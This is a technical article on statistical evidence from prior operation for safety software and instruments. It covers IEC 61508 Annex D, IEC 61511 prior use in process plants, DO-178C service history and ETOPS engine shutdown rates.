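These figures come from the first edition of Part 7 (IEC, 2000). The 2010 edition uses the same scale, as Analog Devices shows by deriving 30 million hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence.

For SIL 3 at 95% confidence, Annex D of the standard requires 3 × 10⁸ operating hours, but Ladkin and Littlewood give 3 × 10⁷ in their table. Schäbe and Braband likewise cite the standard for a minimum of 300,000 hours at SIL 1, where the annex requires 3 million. The discrepancy arises because each SIL band covers a tenfold range of failure rates. The upper limit for SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ per hour, requires 3 × 10⁷ hours, while Annex D uses the lower limit of 10⁻⁸, which requires 3 × 10⁸.

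The annex is therefore stricter than the definition of a SIL. Software that satisfies the annex's SIL 3 row has shown a failure rate low enough for the SIL 4 band. Analog Devices suggests this is because the software is only one part of a safety function, so it gets a tenth of the permitted failure rate. If the software used up the whole 10⁻⁷, nothing would be left for the sensor, the processor and the valve. A supplier who wants credit under Annex D needs the larger figure. The smaller figure is how long a record must be to show that the software's own failure rate is within the SIL 3 band or below it.

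Even the lower rows require a lot of operating experience. Between 2008 and 2010, Loebl worked on a case for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner wanted to use software in new power reactors and argued that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years of continuous running at one site is about 438,000 hours. Reaching the annex's SIL 1 figure at 95% confidence would take seven such sites, and reaching SIL 3 would take nearly 700.

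Suppliers may combine hours from several sites only if every site ran the identical version, the operational profiles are similar, and there is an effective system for reporting failures. The statistical prerequisites must also hold, including that the distribution of inputs in the record is equal to the distribution in operation. The annex does not explain how the requirement for a similar profile relates to the requirement for an equal distribution.

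The annex also has a calculation for showing that past use has exercised a whole program. It assumes that each run tests one of the program's *N* properties at random, like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back. In its example, users have run a program at least 7.5 million times. The analyst estimates that the program has 4,000 properties and that one run in 100 meets the prerequisites, which leaves *n* = 75,000 runs. The chance that at least one property remains untested is then about *N*(1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

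This figure depends heavily on the estimate of *N*. With 8,000 properties, the chance of a gap rises to about one half. The calculation also assumes that every property is equally likely to come up, but people use some features every day and others hardly ever.

The 2003 edition of EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling systems, recommends one million hours of operation for SIL 3 and SIL 4, with at least two years' experience on different equipment, a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. Fifty-seven units could accumulate a million hours in two years. If none failed, that would support a failure rate of no more than 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 1 band. Schäbe and Braband note that EN 50129 does not explain the recommendation further. A million hours is 1/300 of Annex D's figure for SIL 3, so the recommendation makes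 sense only as a supplement to strong development evidence.

### An operating system with 100 million hours

Annex D describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems, library components and compilers. Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, considered that statement a clear sign that the annex needed revising. He and Littlewood explain why in a joint paper, using the example of a client who has a real-time operating system with logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours and wants to use it for a continuous safety function at SIL 3.

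By the annex's table, the record is long enough for SIL 2 at either confidence level but is only a third of what SIL 3 requires at 95%. Ladkin and Littlewood, who use the upper limit of the band, describe the same record as far more than SIL 3 requires. Their objection to the claim would still apply if the client had ten times as many hours.

The formula applied to the operating hours assumes a Poisson process. An operating system does not obviously fit that model, because it keeps a great deal in memory and its response to a sensor reading may depend on anything that has happened since it started. It could plausibly start afresh only when it boots up, so Ladkin and Littlewood define one run as everything from boot-up to shutdown.

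All the data that the system receives during a run, including its relative timing, then forms a single input. If the average run lasted 1,000 hours, the client's logs contain 100,000 inputs, each an enormously long sequence of events. It is very unlikely that any two are the same or that any will occur again. Together they cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

Statistical inference is possible from a sparse sample. Opinion polls work although they reach only a small fraction of voters, and 100,000 failure-free runs would still limit the probability of failure to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the limit applies only to future runs from the same distribution. If inputs repeated, the client could compare how often each one occurred in the old use with how often it would occur in the new one, but this is impossible when every input has occurred exactly once.

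Ladkin and Littlewood go further and argue that exactly the recorded subset of inputs would have to occur in the future. A sampling argument requires less, since a sample can support conclusions about inputs it does not contain. However, they are right that the client has to establish that the two distributions match and cannot do so from the logs alone. They say it "remains a mystery" how anyone could establish this in a practical case.

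Another obstacle is that logs usually record clock times, which never recur, so someone has to convert them into relative times before making any comparison. Booting up also may not provide a clean start. Ladkin and Littlewood report a colleague's observation that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uninitialised at boot-up to seed its random-number generator. Data from one run can therefore affect the next, so the runs are no longer independent.

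The client might do better with a narrower claim about a function that returns to a defined state at regular intervals. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that the inputs to such a function between two resets can count as one input. The supplier has to prove that the function starts every cycle in the defined state, or identify each exception and exclude it from the statistics. A function that reads two sensors and resets every second has inputs simple enough to compare between plants. The operating system underneath would still need its own justification, perhaps by Route 3S.

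### The dispute over similar use

Ladkin and Littlewood require an identical distribution of inputs, perfect detection of failures, and software that is "effectively stateless", meaning that nothing left over from one run affects the next. Schäbe and Braband cite Ladkin and Littlewood's paper as an example of work that starts from elementary models, such as balls in an urn, and arrives at very restrictive requirements. Schäbe and Braband instead use a limit theorem that allows weaker assumptions.

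In their model, each output can depend on every input so far:

*A*ₙ = *F*(*E*ₙ, *E*ₙ₋₁, …, *E*₁)

The software may therefore remember as much as it likes. Let *X*ᵢ(*t*) be the number of failures that fault *i* has caused by time *t*. If the fault causes one failure every *a*ᵢ hours on average, the expected value of *X*ᵢ(*t*) is *t*/*a*ᵢ. The total number of failures is the sum over all the faults. The theorem, which the mathematician Grigelionis published in 1963, shows that this total approaches a Poisson process with rate

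λ = Σ 1/*a*ᵢ

as the faults become more numerous and each becomes less likely to show itself in any given period. For example, 200 independent faults that each cause a failure once in 2 × 10¹⁰ hours would together produce a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This is a good argument against requiring every program to be stateless. An operating system could have a nearly constant failure rate, whatever it keeps in memory, if it runs for months in a steady environment, encounters rare faults at random and restarts after each failure. But the theorem is about large numbers of faults, and well-made safety software may have only two or three left, in which case the pattern of failures depends on what triggers those few.

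Suppose the operating system counts hundredths of a second in a 32-bit counter and crashes when the counter overflows, after 497 days. If every machine in the client's logs restarted at least once a year, the fault would not appear in 10⁸ hours of operation. But a machine in the new plant would crash after 497 days without a restart. Schäbe and Braband's conditions exclude this case because the trigger is not a random outside influence. However, an assessor who did not know about the counter would have no reason to think the conditions had failed. Ladkin and Littlewood's definition of a run at least makes the assessor ask how long the recorded runs lasted.

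Schäbe and Braband accept a new use that is similar to the old one but do not specify how similar it has to be. If no input is more than *k* times as likely in the new use as in the old one, the probability of failure can increase by a factor of *k* at most. With the client's limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, *k* could be 3 and the failure rate would still be below 10⁻⁷, so the two input distributions do not have to be identical.

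The same calculation shows why Ladkin and Littlewood are so strict. If an input never occurs in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, there is no finite *k*, and no amount of past operation gives a limit, even if the two profiles are otherwise almost the same. Their main example is such an input, a combination that switches the software into a hidden maintenance mode.

Schäbe and Braband are closer to Ladkin and Littlewood on failure detection. They also want users to record every failure, while Annex D requires only an adequate mechanism for detecting failures. The two pairs disagree more about what a standard should demand. Schäbe and Braband want committees to make engineers' work as easy as possible by setting minimum requirements, and assessors to make sure that suppliers meet them. Ladkin and Littlewood want the safety case to document that each mathematical condition holds.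 Clause 7.4.10 is nearer to the first approach, since it accepts conditions that are sufficiently close and relies on an impact analysis for the rest. The 2016 specification, which warns about hidden states, is nearer to the second.

### The third edition

The IEC has revised both Annex D and the software requirements for a third edition. Genorma's catalogue entry for *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists new wording, explanations and examples for the annex. According to Genorma's entry for *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, Part 3 will incorporate the requirements of the 2016 specification and extend them to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability rates an element's protection against design faults from 1 to 4, where each grade corresponds to the SIL of the functions the element is suited to.

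Suppliers of reused software will therefore have requirements to follow above SIL 2, the limit of the 2016 specification. But if the revised annex keeps the existing figures, a claim at the highest level will need 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours at 95% confidence, which is about ten years of continuous operation by 34,000 identical copies.

Sources disagree about when the new edition will appear. IEC sent its draft of Part 7, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), to national committees on 14 February 2025 for a vote that closed on 9 May. Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025 TK 065* (2026) reports that the committees accepted all seven draft parts. The United States and the Netherlands voted against Parts 1 and 4, and Denmark voted against Part 4. *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a project page from the Albanian standards body DPS, dates the registration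 of Part 7's final text to 4 June 2026.

In December 2026, suppliers and assessors are still working with the 2010 edition. According to Genorma, voting on the final drafts of Parts 3 and 7 of the next edition closed on 13 November, and both parts are still in development. One catalogue had given 7 September 2026 as the publication date for Part 7. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives a forecast of early 2027 for the new edition, which fits the November vote better. The page is out of date on one point, since it gives early 2026 for the draft that national committees had already voted on in 2025.

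## Prior use of sensors and valves in process plants

IEC 61508 mostly concerns the companies that make safety equipment. Refineries, chemical plants and similar sites follow IEC 61511, whose "prior use" provision lets a plant select a device based on its record in similar service. Prior use is the process industry's counterpart to Route 2S, except that the device's user makes the claim, usually for a sensor or a valve.

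The sensors and valves form part of a safety instrumented system, which brings a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a reactor, and a logic solver, usually an industrial computer, compares the reading with a limit. If the reading exceeds the limit, a valve closes to cut off the feed. In a well-run plant, the system may go years without having to act.

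### Why plants keep devices they know

Staff at a plant that has used one model of transmitter for 20 years know how often it fails and how to recognise a failure. A certified replacement may have better documentation but no record in that plant's fluids. Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has served on the American committee for safety systems since 1994, gives an example in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025). A refinery measured the level of a dirty, corrosive liquid in a vessel with displacers, an old type of float-like instrument, but chose certified differential pressure transmitters for its new safety system. Deposits soon caked over the transmitters' diaphragms, and operators noticed only because a normally noisy reading had gone flat. Cleaning the transmitters meant shutting down the refinery, so it went back to displacers. The displacers had failed often,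 but staff recognised the failures and could flush the instruments without stopping the plant.

### Who makes the claim

Clause 11.5 of IEC 61511-1 lets the user select a device that complies with IEC 61508 or justify one by prior use. Neither route requires a third-party certificate, though many plants want one because they do not trust a manufacturer's own word. Manufacturers who want to claim that their devices are suitable for safety systems are outside the scope of IEC 61511-1, which refers them to IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Purchasers Hymn sheet* (2017) tells buyers that a salesperson or supplier cannot offer prior use as evidence. The user may ask a supplier or system integrator to do the prior-use assessment, but remains responsible for it.

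Marszal describes a plant in northern Ohio that makes chemicals so reactive that one wall of the building is meant to give way in an explosion. The plant wanted a new type of flow switch to stop a pump before the liquid inside overheated. The switch's maker had never heard of IEC 61508 and the plant had never used the switch, so the plant could rely on neither certification nor its own prior use. The plant then passed on the maker's assurance that customers with similar processes were satisfied. Marszal rejected this because the maker had something to sell. He would have given weight to records from the company's sister plant, or from a neighbouring plant whose engineers his client could question. He advised installing the switch as an indicator or alarm for a couple of years and collecting data.

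### What the user has to show

The user needs four kinds of evidence. The first is evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, since a good record is of little use if the next device with the same model number is different. The device must also be adequately identified, so that experience with a company's displacers is not used to justify its radar gauges. It must have performed well in a similar operating environment, so a record from clean natural gas cannot justify a transmitter for dirty refinery gas. Finally, there must be enough operating experience. The current edition also requires a specific revision number for each device, and after any change the user must justify why the old evidence still applies.

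Experience from ordinary process control also counts, because sensors and valves usually behave the same way in safety and non-safety service, according to a note in clause 11.5. This is convincing for a pressure transmitter, which measures continuously in either role, but less so for valves. A control valve moves all day, while a shutdown valve may stand open for a year and then have to close at once. Another note in the clause gives this difference as a reason why failure rates vary. A record from control valves may contain few cases of a valve sticking after a long rest, a failure that matters a great deal for shutdown.

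The clause sets no minimum number of hours. One note suggests that establishing prior use takes much less operating experience than estimating a failure rate statistically. Marszal disagrees, although he sits on the committee. His rule of thumb is that the user needs at least as many device-years of experience as the mean time to dangerous failure assumed in the plant's reliability calculation. If that time is 100 years, 100 devices in service for one year would be enough.

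If none of the 100 devices fails, the record gives only about 63% confidence in the assumed rate. Under the first edition (IEC, 2003), a failure rate based on previous use needs at least 70% confidence, which would take 120 device-years without a failure. Reaching 95% would take 300 device-years. The note that Marszal dislikes makes most sense for mistakes in specification or installation, which tend to show up early, and least sense for rare design faults.

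### Limits on programmable devices

Most modern transmitters contain software. The standard therefore adds conditions that depend on how freely the user can program a device and on the SIL of the safety function.

| Device | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program (smart transmitter) | Evidence must cover the settings and functions in use | Same as SIL 1 | Also an assessment of random and systematic failures |
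| Limited programming (industrial controller) | Also measures against the controller's unsafe failures | Also a formal assessment with 11 further items | No prior use |
| Full programming language | IEC 61508 only | IEC 61508 only | IEC 61508 only |

The user of a smart transmitter cannot change its program but may be able to change hundreds of settings. Each setting that could affect safety needs a deliberate choice, even if that choice is to keep the default.

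An ordinary industrial controller takes far more work. If its processor hangs, its outputs freeze and the valve never receives the command to close. Marszal explains that the usual remedy is a watchdog timer, which receives a pulse from the program on every cycle. If the pulses stop, the timer cuts power to the valves so that they move to their safe positions. Engineers also have to wire each input to two channels and check that each output has changed as commanded. Certified safety controllers have these features built in, so buying one usually costs less.

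For SIL 2, the formal assessment includes inserting faults into the controller. The 2003 text also prohibits the controller from using artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration. Marszal has done such an assessment for only two companies. One of them had many uncertified controllers on platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, where replacing them would have cost even more than the assessment. In practice, then, prior use is mainly used to qualify sensors and valves.

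### Lists and databases

Many plants record their experience in a list of approved devices. IEC 61511 accepts such a list as support for a prior-use claim if the plant updates it regularly, adds a device only after sufficient experience, and removes any device with a poor history. Where relevant, the list must also name the process in which the device worked. The list shows which devices the plant approved, but an assessor who wants a failure rate still needs their operating hours and number of failures. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* points out that IEC 61511 requires reliability data to be credible, traceable, documented and justified.

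Companies pool their data because few have enough devices of one type. Offshore operators in the North Sea share a database called OREDA. exida's *Who cares about field failure data?* praises OREDA but finds it hard to use for safety functions because its categories are very generic. The American chemical industry set up a Process Equipment Reliability Database. In *Where For Art Thou Failure Rate Data*, Arner and Angstadt stress the importance of defining failure modes for it. A combined failure rate means little if one plant counts a slow valve as failed and another does not.

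NAMUR, a German-based association of companies that use automation in process plants, offers its members a web tool for reporting malfunctions. Someone has to verify each report before the tool accepts it. The tool then calculates reliability figures, which a company can compare with anonymous data from other members and use in a prior-use claim.

### Proof tests

A shutdown valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until it has to close. Normal operation therefore adds hours to the record without revealing this kind of failure. Plants look for such failures with proof tests, in which staff deliberately operate a device to check that it still works. NAMUR's *NA 106 has been revised* reports that plants often test once a year. Staff can test the whole chain at once, from the fluid at the sensor to the fluid at the valve, or test it in parts.

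Lundteigen says that staff should enter each failure in the maintenance system, and that a specialist should classify it as safe or dangerous, and as random or systematic. The specialist should also note whether the equipment reported the failure automatically or the failure stayed hidden until a test. The plant should regularly recalculate the rate of hidden dangerous failures and use it to update the probability of failure on demand. If that probability is too high, the plant has to test more often or replace the equipment, and if it is comfortably low, the plant can test less often.

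### An illustrative example with 200 valves

Suppose a company has 200 shutdown valves of the same type and revision in similar service, and tests each one every year. Over five years they accumulate 200 × 5 × 8,760 = 8.76 million hours. The tests find two valves that would not have closed. From the chi-squared formula, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures is

λ = 6.30 / 8,760,000 ≈ 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

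A valve that fails between two tests stays failed until the next one. Since the failure can happen at any time in the year, it lasts half a year on average. The average probability of failure on demand, for a test interval *T*, is therefore about

λ*T*/2 = 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.003

This is within the SIL 2 band. At 70% confidence the figure would be 0.0018, which is also within the band. The sensor and logic solver have to share what remains of the 0.01 limit.

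The company has observed 1,000 tests with two failures, which is weaker evidence than the figure of 8.76 million hours suggests. Without the tests, those hours would provide almost no information about whether the valves can close.

### When the test misses failures

Proof tests do not find everything. A valve may close smoothly when the pipe is empty but jam against full flow, or it may close and still leak. Such a failure stays in place until someone overhauls the valve or a real emergency exposes it. Suppose the valves go ten years between overhauls, and let *c* be the fraction of dangerous failures that the yearly test can find. The two failures in the log now put a bound on *c*λ, so the bound on λ itself is higher. Failures that the test can find last half a year on average, while the others last five years:

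average probability of failure on demand ≈ *c*λ × (1 year)/2 + (1 − *c*)λ × (10 years)/2

| Failures the test can find | Bound on λ per hour | Average probability of failure on demand | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0031 | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | SIL 2 |
| 80% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.011 | SIL 1 |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.035 | SIL 1 |

All four rows come from the same test log, so the company cannot tell from the log which row applies. It has to estimate *c* by studying how the valve can fail and what the test exercises. Testing more often helps little if the test is poor. In the last row, two tests a year would reduce the probability only from 0.035 to 0.033.

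### Thin records and silent changes

Critics of prior use mostly accept the principle but doubt that users' records are good enough. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, says that 15 years of using a device is not enough without documented and statistically significant failure data, and reports that many users admit they lack it. exida, a certification company, calls many users' data systems quite weak. Both companies have a commercial interest in certified equipment, but the arithmetic supports them. A plant with 20 valves instead of 200, and no failures in five years, could claim a probability of failure on demand of 0.015 at 95% confidence, which meets only SIL 1. At 70% confidence it could claim 0.006, which meets SIL 2.

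Marszal reads the standard as requiring only that the evidence be available, so a plant need not write up its case in advance. This reduces the work of making a claim but raises the risk that the plant will discover too late that data are missing. The 61508 Association is stricter and lists proof of regular updates and reviews among the minimum records.

Repairs can also go unrecorded, because much of the reporting depends on people. A technician who frees a sticking valve during another job may never file a report. With 200 valves, the example leaves room for quite a few such omissions, but a small plant would not. The true number of failures in the example would have to reach 13 before the bound for the valves alone rose above 0.01.

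Firmware is harder to track because a maker may revise it without changing the model number. Suppose each of the 200 valves has an electronic positioner, and the maker changed its firmware after the fourth year. If the company cannot justify carrying over the earlier evidence, it has only 200 tests of the new version. With no failures in those tests, the bound would be 0.0075, and with one it would be 0.012, which is outside SIL 2. A change procedure protects the plant only if its staff are told about the change, which is one reason the standard covers the maker's configuration management.

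### What users' associations reply

Process Engineering's *Namur highlights 'proven-in-use' safety issue* (2010) reports that NAMUR warned plant operators that year that they remain responsible for checking that a device labelled proven in use suits their process. In *Prior use*, EEMUA, another association of equipment users, asks for verifiable experience and data from very similar applications.

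The associations' main argument is that a certificate leaves out how well a device suits the process it touches. NAMUR's *NE 130 has been revised* says that usually neither the maker nor a certificate can guarantee this suitability, and describes prior use as an effective way to avoid systematic faults, especially where a device meets the process. The clogged diaphragms at Marszal's refinery were a fault of this kind. NAMUR considers the standard's requirements on operating experience basic, and its 2023 recommendation gives plants several ways to qualify a device.

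Summers's *IEC 61508 Product Approvals* cites industry guidelines in which manufacturers' theoretical times to dangerous failure for pressure transmitters were three to ten times longer than those in owners' data. Rockwell Automation says that some certificates rely on cycling tests, such as switching a solenoid 12 million times, which do not represent a device that rarely moves. BIC Magazine's *Approved equipment selection creates reliability* (2017) argues that manufacturers sell much certified equipment with a SIL claim at least one level too high for the installed device.

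NAMUR, however, says its malfunction data show that devices are in many cases much more reliable than their makers indicate, so plants could test them less often. Summers reports the opposite. They may be looking at different devices, or defining a device differently, since a plugged pipe counts as a device failure only if the pipe is considered part of the device. But missing malfunction reports would also make devices look more reliable than they are. A plant that wants to lengthen its test interval should first check how complete its reports are.

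The user has good reason to want both a certificate and a record of prior use, because the certificate can cover design work that the user never sees, while the plant's record covers corrosion, deposits and installation. Marszal wants prior experience even with certified devices, and the words "and/or" in clause 11.5 allow the user to combine the two routes.

### The current edition

IEC 61511 did not change in 2025. The set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment. IEC (2016) gives a stability date of 2028, and the committee intends to leave the text unchanged until then. 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61511?* says that a third edition is under consideration, and NAMUR's *WG 4.5 Functional Safety* lists a review of the standard among the group's topics. EEMUA (2025) has issued a second edition of its guide to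 applying IEC 61511. The new edition of IEC 61508 may be published before the next edition of IEC 61511, which would then still refer to the 2010 version of IEC 61508 for devices that do not rely on prior use.

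## Service history of airborne software

In civil aviation, a product service history claim offers a record of software already in use to replace or supplement the development evidence that DO-178C normally requires. A process plant can decide for itself to trust a device, but the equivalent claim in aviation counts only if a certification authority agrees to it, usually the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to the *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), manufacturers want to use service history to reuse much the same kinds of product as suppliers in other industries do.

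### Objectives in place of a failure rate

Under DO-178C, engineers first work out how a software failure could affect the aircraft. The worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers have to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
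| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

Most of the objectives concern verification. For example, developers have to show that the code complies with its detailed requirements and that these requirements comply with those for the whole system. At Level A, they also need modified condition/decision coverage, which means tests in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself.

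The limits in the table apply to an effect on the aircraft. Engineers use them for hardware but do not assign a share to the software, because DO-178B's committee declined to set a figure for it. DO-178B also rules out treating a software level as a failure rate.

This makes service history an awkward fit, since a record of operation is mainly evidence of how often something fails. In a companion volume, *Software Service History Report*, Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) point out that DO-178B calls for an acceptable error rate from applicants but excludes software reliability figures from the safety assessment. They call this an inherent contradiction and list removing it as the first item of further work. In their view, the committee avoided the problem by making credit depend on a qualitative judgment of whether the record is relevant and sufficient.

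### The conditions in section 12.3.4

Section 12.3.4 of DO-178C keeps service history as one of several alternatives to the normal route. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study for the FAA, sets out the conditions for using it.

The earlier environment has to be relevant to the new one. The applicant analyses whether past use exercised the needed functions in all operating modes and with the relevant combinations of inputs. The applicant also has to address any differences in computer hardware. Any code that was switched off during the service period must stay off in the new aircraft, because the record contains no evidence about it.

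Length of service must be measured in a suitable unit, such as flight hours or demands. DO-178C does not set a minimum, so the applicant and the authority agree on one case by case. An earlier committee discussed minimum periods for different levels of ground software but could not reach consensus, because the proposals came from software reliability theory, which some members considered immature.

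The software and the supporting evidence must have been under configuration control throughout the service period. The applicant identifies each change and analyses whether the earlier record still applies. Problem reports must be complete enough to show which failures were related to safety, what caused them and which ones the supplier fixed.

The applicant sets out its case for service history credit in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which it agrees with the authority. Under DO-178B, the plan also had to define what counted as an error, explain how the applicant had counted service hours, and propose an acceptable error rate. Ferrell and Ferrell's worksheets include a question on whether the applicant chose that rate before analysing the data. An applicant who has already seen the data can choose a rate that the software meets. If the measured rate is higher than the proposed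 rate, the applicant has to analyse the errors and review them with the authority.

### What assessors ask

The two volumes by Ferrell and Ferrell are the most detailed attempt to turn these conditions into an assessment. The FAA lists both in its *Research Reports*, which do not represent official policy or guidance. Their worksheets contain nearly 90 questions, half about problem reporting and the rest about operation, environment and time.

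Some failures never reach the log. Users who find a way round a problem tend to stop reporting it, and a supplier may record a fault only once, however often it occurs. Some products keep running and produce wrong results with no sign of failure. An engineer at an FAA conference in 2001 said that military units report problems freely while equipment is under warranty, but report fewer once they have to pay for repairs. Ferrell and Ferrell suggest comparing the log with the number of service calls and the history of warranty claims.

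Patches split the service record into separate histories for different versions, because some users install them and others do not. DO-178B did not specify when to restart the service-history count after a change. Engineers at the conference concluded that it should restart after a failure that affects safety, which is more lenient than Littlewood's advice to treat any repaired program as new.

The questions about operation cover people and procedures as well as software. The error rate may be low because well-trained operators noticed and corrected mistakes. The system around the software can also hide its weaknesses by filtering out abnormal inputs. If the new aircraft lacks that filter, the software will receive inputs it never had to handle before. Under DO-278A, the related standard for ground systems, the applicant can either keep the same protection or test the software with the inputs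 that were filtered out.

Ferrell and Ferrell illustrate the importance of environment with the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991. Its designers had expected it to defend against aircraft for a few hours at a time, but its crew left it running for days, and an uncorrected drift in its clock grew until it caused the failure. A log of many short runs would not have revealed this problem, nor would one have revealed a later power fault on the Boeing 787.

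A strict rule that service history must come from a similar environment excludes most of the evidence for widely used software. In one of Ferrell and Ferrell's examples, 10,000 copies are in use but only ten are in conditions like the proposed ones. The other 9,990 may well have exposed more latent faults, because they received a wider variety of inputs, but their hours cannot count towards the error rate. Ferrell and Ferrell argue that safety problems found in those copies should still concern the assessor. This seems right, since a failure in any environment shows that the fault exists, even though failure-free hours in a different environment are weak evidence about the new use.

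Flight hours can also overstate how long a software function has been in use. The engineers at the conference discussed functions that run for only a small part of a flight, such as a satellite navigation function that runs for 150 seconds. If flights last two hours on average, that function runs for only about 21,000 hours in a million flight hours, or 500,000 flights. For software used only during landing, the number of landings is a better measure.

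### What service history can replace

DO-178B's objectives fall into six areas: planning, development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. Ferrell and Ferrell find that service history is relevant to only two of them. Problem reports are evidence about configuration management, and years of operation are a kind of verification.

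Verification is the more promising of the two because it accounts for about 60% of the objectives. Applicants would like a set number of service hours to count in place of a particular objective, such as modified condition/decision coverage. Two groups of specialists tried to draw up a table of these equivalents, but neither version won general acceptance. One obstacle is that a service record rarely shows which parts of the code ran, so a function with no reported problems may have worked perfectly or may never have been used.

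Ferrell and Ferrell suggest measuring which code ran in service and then testing the rest. They say the length of the service record would then no longer matter. It would still matter, because a line of code can run correctly a thousand times and then fail on a new input. However, the measurement would at least identify the parts of the program for which the record contains no evidence.

For the remaining areas, an applicant can look for surviving development records or study the pattern of problem reports. A jump in reports after each release suggests poor testing by the supplier. The aircraft's designers can also limit the harm the software could do, for example by separating it from critical functions or adding an independent monitor. Such protection complicates the system, which can introduce new risks.

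### Success at the highest levels

The current guidance is the FAA's *AC 20-115D* and EASA's matching AMC 20-115D, both from 2017. They recognise DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, so an applicant who uses it and wants credit for service history has to satisfy section 12.3.4. The FAA also gives some credit for experience with a development process. A company may reuse a process from DO-178B if the process has no known deficiencies and has produced software at the same level or higher for a certified product.

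Successful claims based on the software's own service record appear to be rare. Mutuel and colleagues reported in 2016 that certification projects were not considering service history for software, and were considering it for electronic hardware only at Level D. The study therefore had no real software data for its examples. Mutuel and colleagues also turned the existing guidance into a decision chart, and most of its branches ended in rejection of the record.

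Ferrell and Ferrell record one success, which an engineer described at the 2001 conference. The applicant had ten years of data from about 280 aircraft, covering about 75,000 documented hours and three well-defined updates. The software was Level B only because an independent monitor checked it; otherwise it would have been Level A. The applicant argued that the system met the regulations directly, rather than using service hours to claim credit for individual objectives.

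Even with no failures in those 75,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 400 times the limit for a hazardous effect. The case must therefore have relied heavily on other evidence, including the monitor. Another comment from the same session was that authorities could allow a lot of latitude at Level D but probably none at Level A.

Mutuel and colleagues propose a simpler scheme with minimum periods of service. Let *P* be the permitted probability of the effect on the aircraft and *C* the contribution of the reused part, which is roughly the chance that its failure leads to that effect. The part's own failure probability must then be below *P*/*C*, and the applicant has to show no more than one failure in *C*/*P* hours. They recommend at least a million hours of service at Level A, 10,000 at Level B, 100 at Level C and one at Level D.

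All four figures correspond to a *C* of 1/1,000. At Level A, for instance, *C*/*P* is 10⁻³/10⁻⁹, or 10⁶ hours. If a software failure would lead directly to a catastrophe, *C* is 1 and the formula requires a billion hours. Mutuel and colleagues acknowledge that *C* is hard to justify. They also assume, for lack of statistics, that design faults cause failures as often as random faults do. Even a million hours without a failure would give only about 63% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁶. The proposal therefore makes the target reachable mostly by assuming that other parts of the aircraft will contain the failure.

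Their advice on data collection is easier to accept. They recommend designing products to record the conditions of each failure and the operating time since the last reset, because service history is unlikely to be good enough if nobody thinks about it until certification. These records would help an assessor judge relevance and count exposure, but they would not make up for a short operating history.

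### Engines and the distance from an airport

Aviation authorities grant credit for a measured failure rate when the rate is high enough to measure. A twin-engine airliner normally has to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at its one-engine speed. Approval for extended operations (ETOPS), an example of this credit, lets it fly further away and take more direct routes across oceans.

Appendix K to Part 25 of the US aviation regulations sets the conditions for the aircraft's design. Under its service experience method, the world fleet of the same aircraft-engine combination must accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours, though the FAA may accept fewer if other factors compensate. The fleet's 12-month average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns must also be low enough for the approval the manufacturer wants. The first two columns below give the rule's thresholds, and the others follow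 from the Poisson model.

| Maximum diversion time | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Most that would show the rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 1 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | Even none is not enough |

About 31 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would accumulate the required engine-hours in one year. At the 180-minute threshold rate, they would have about five shutdowns, so an engine with ten times that rate would be obvious. The same aircraft would fly about 125,000 hours in that year, and an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have about one chance in 8,000 of occurring. If the event's true rate were a thousand times higher, there would still be an 88% chance that the fleet had no such event.

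The FAA compares the observed average with the threshold and does not require a 95% bound. If all 250,000 engine-hours fell within the 12 months, a fleet with a true rate of 0.04, twice the 180-minute limit, would still have about a 7% chance of recording five shutdowns or fewer. That risk is tolerable because one shutdown rarely causes an accident and the measurement continues after approval. Manufacturers have to report shutdowns and rates to the FAA, normally every month, so the agency would soon notice a bad engine.

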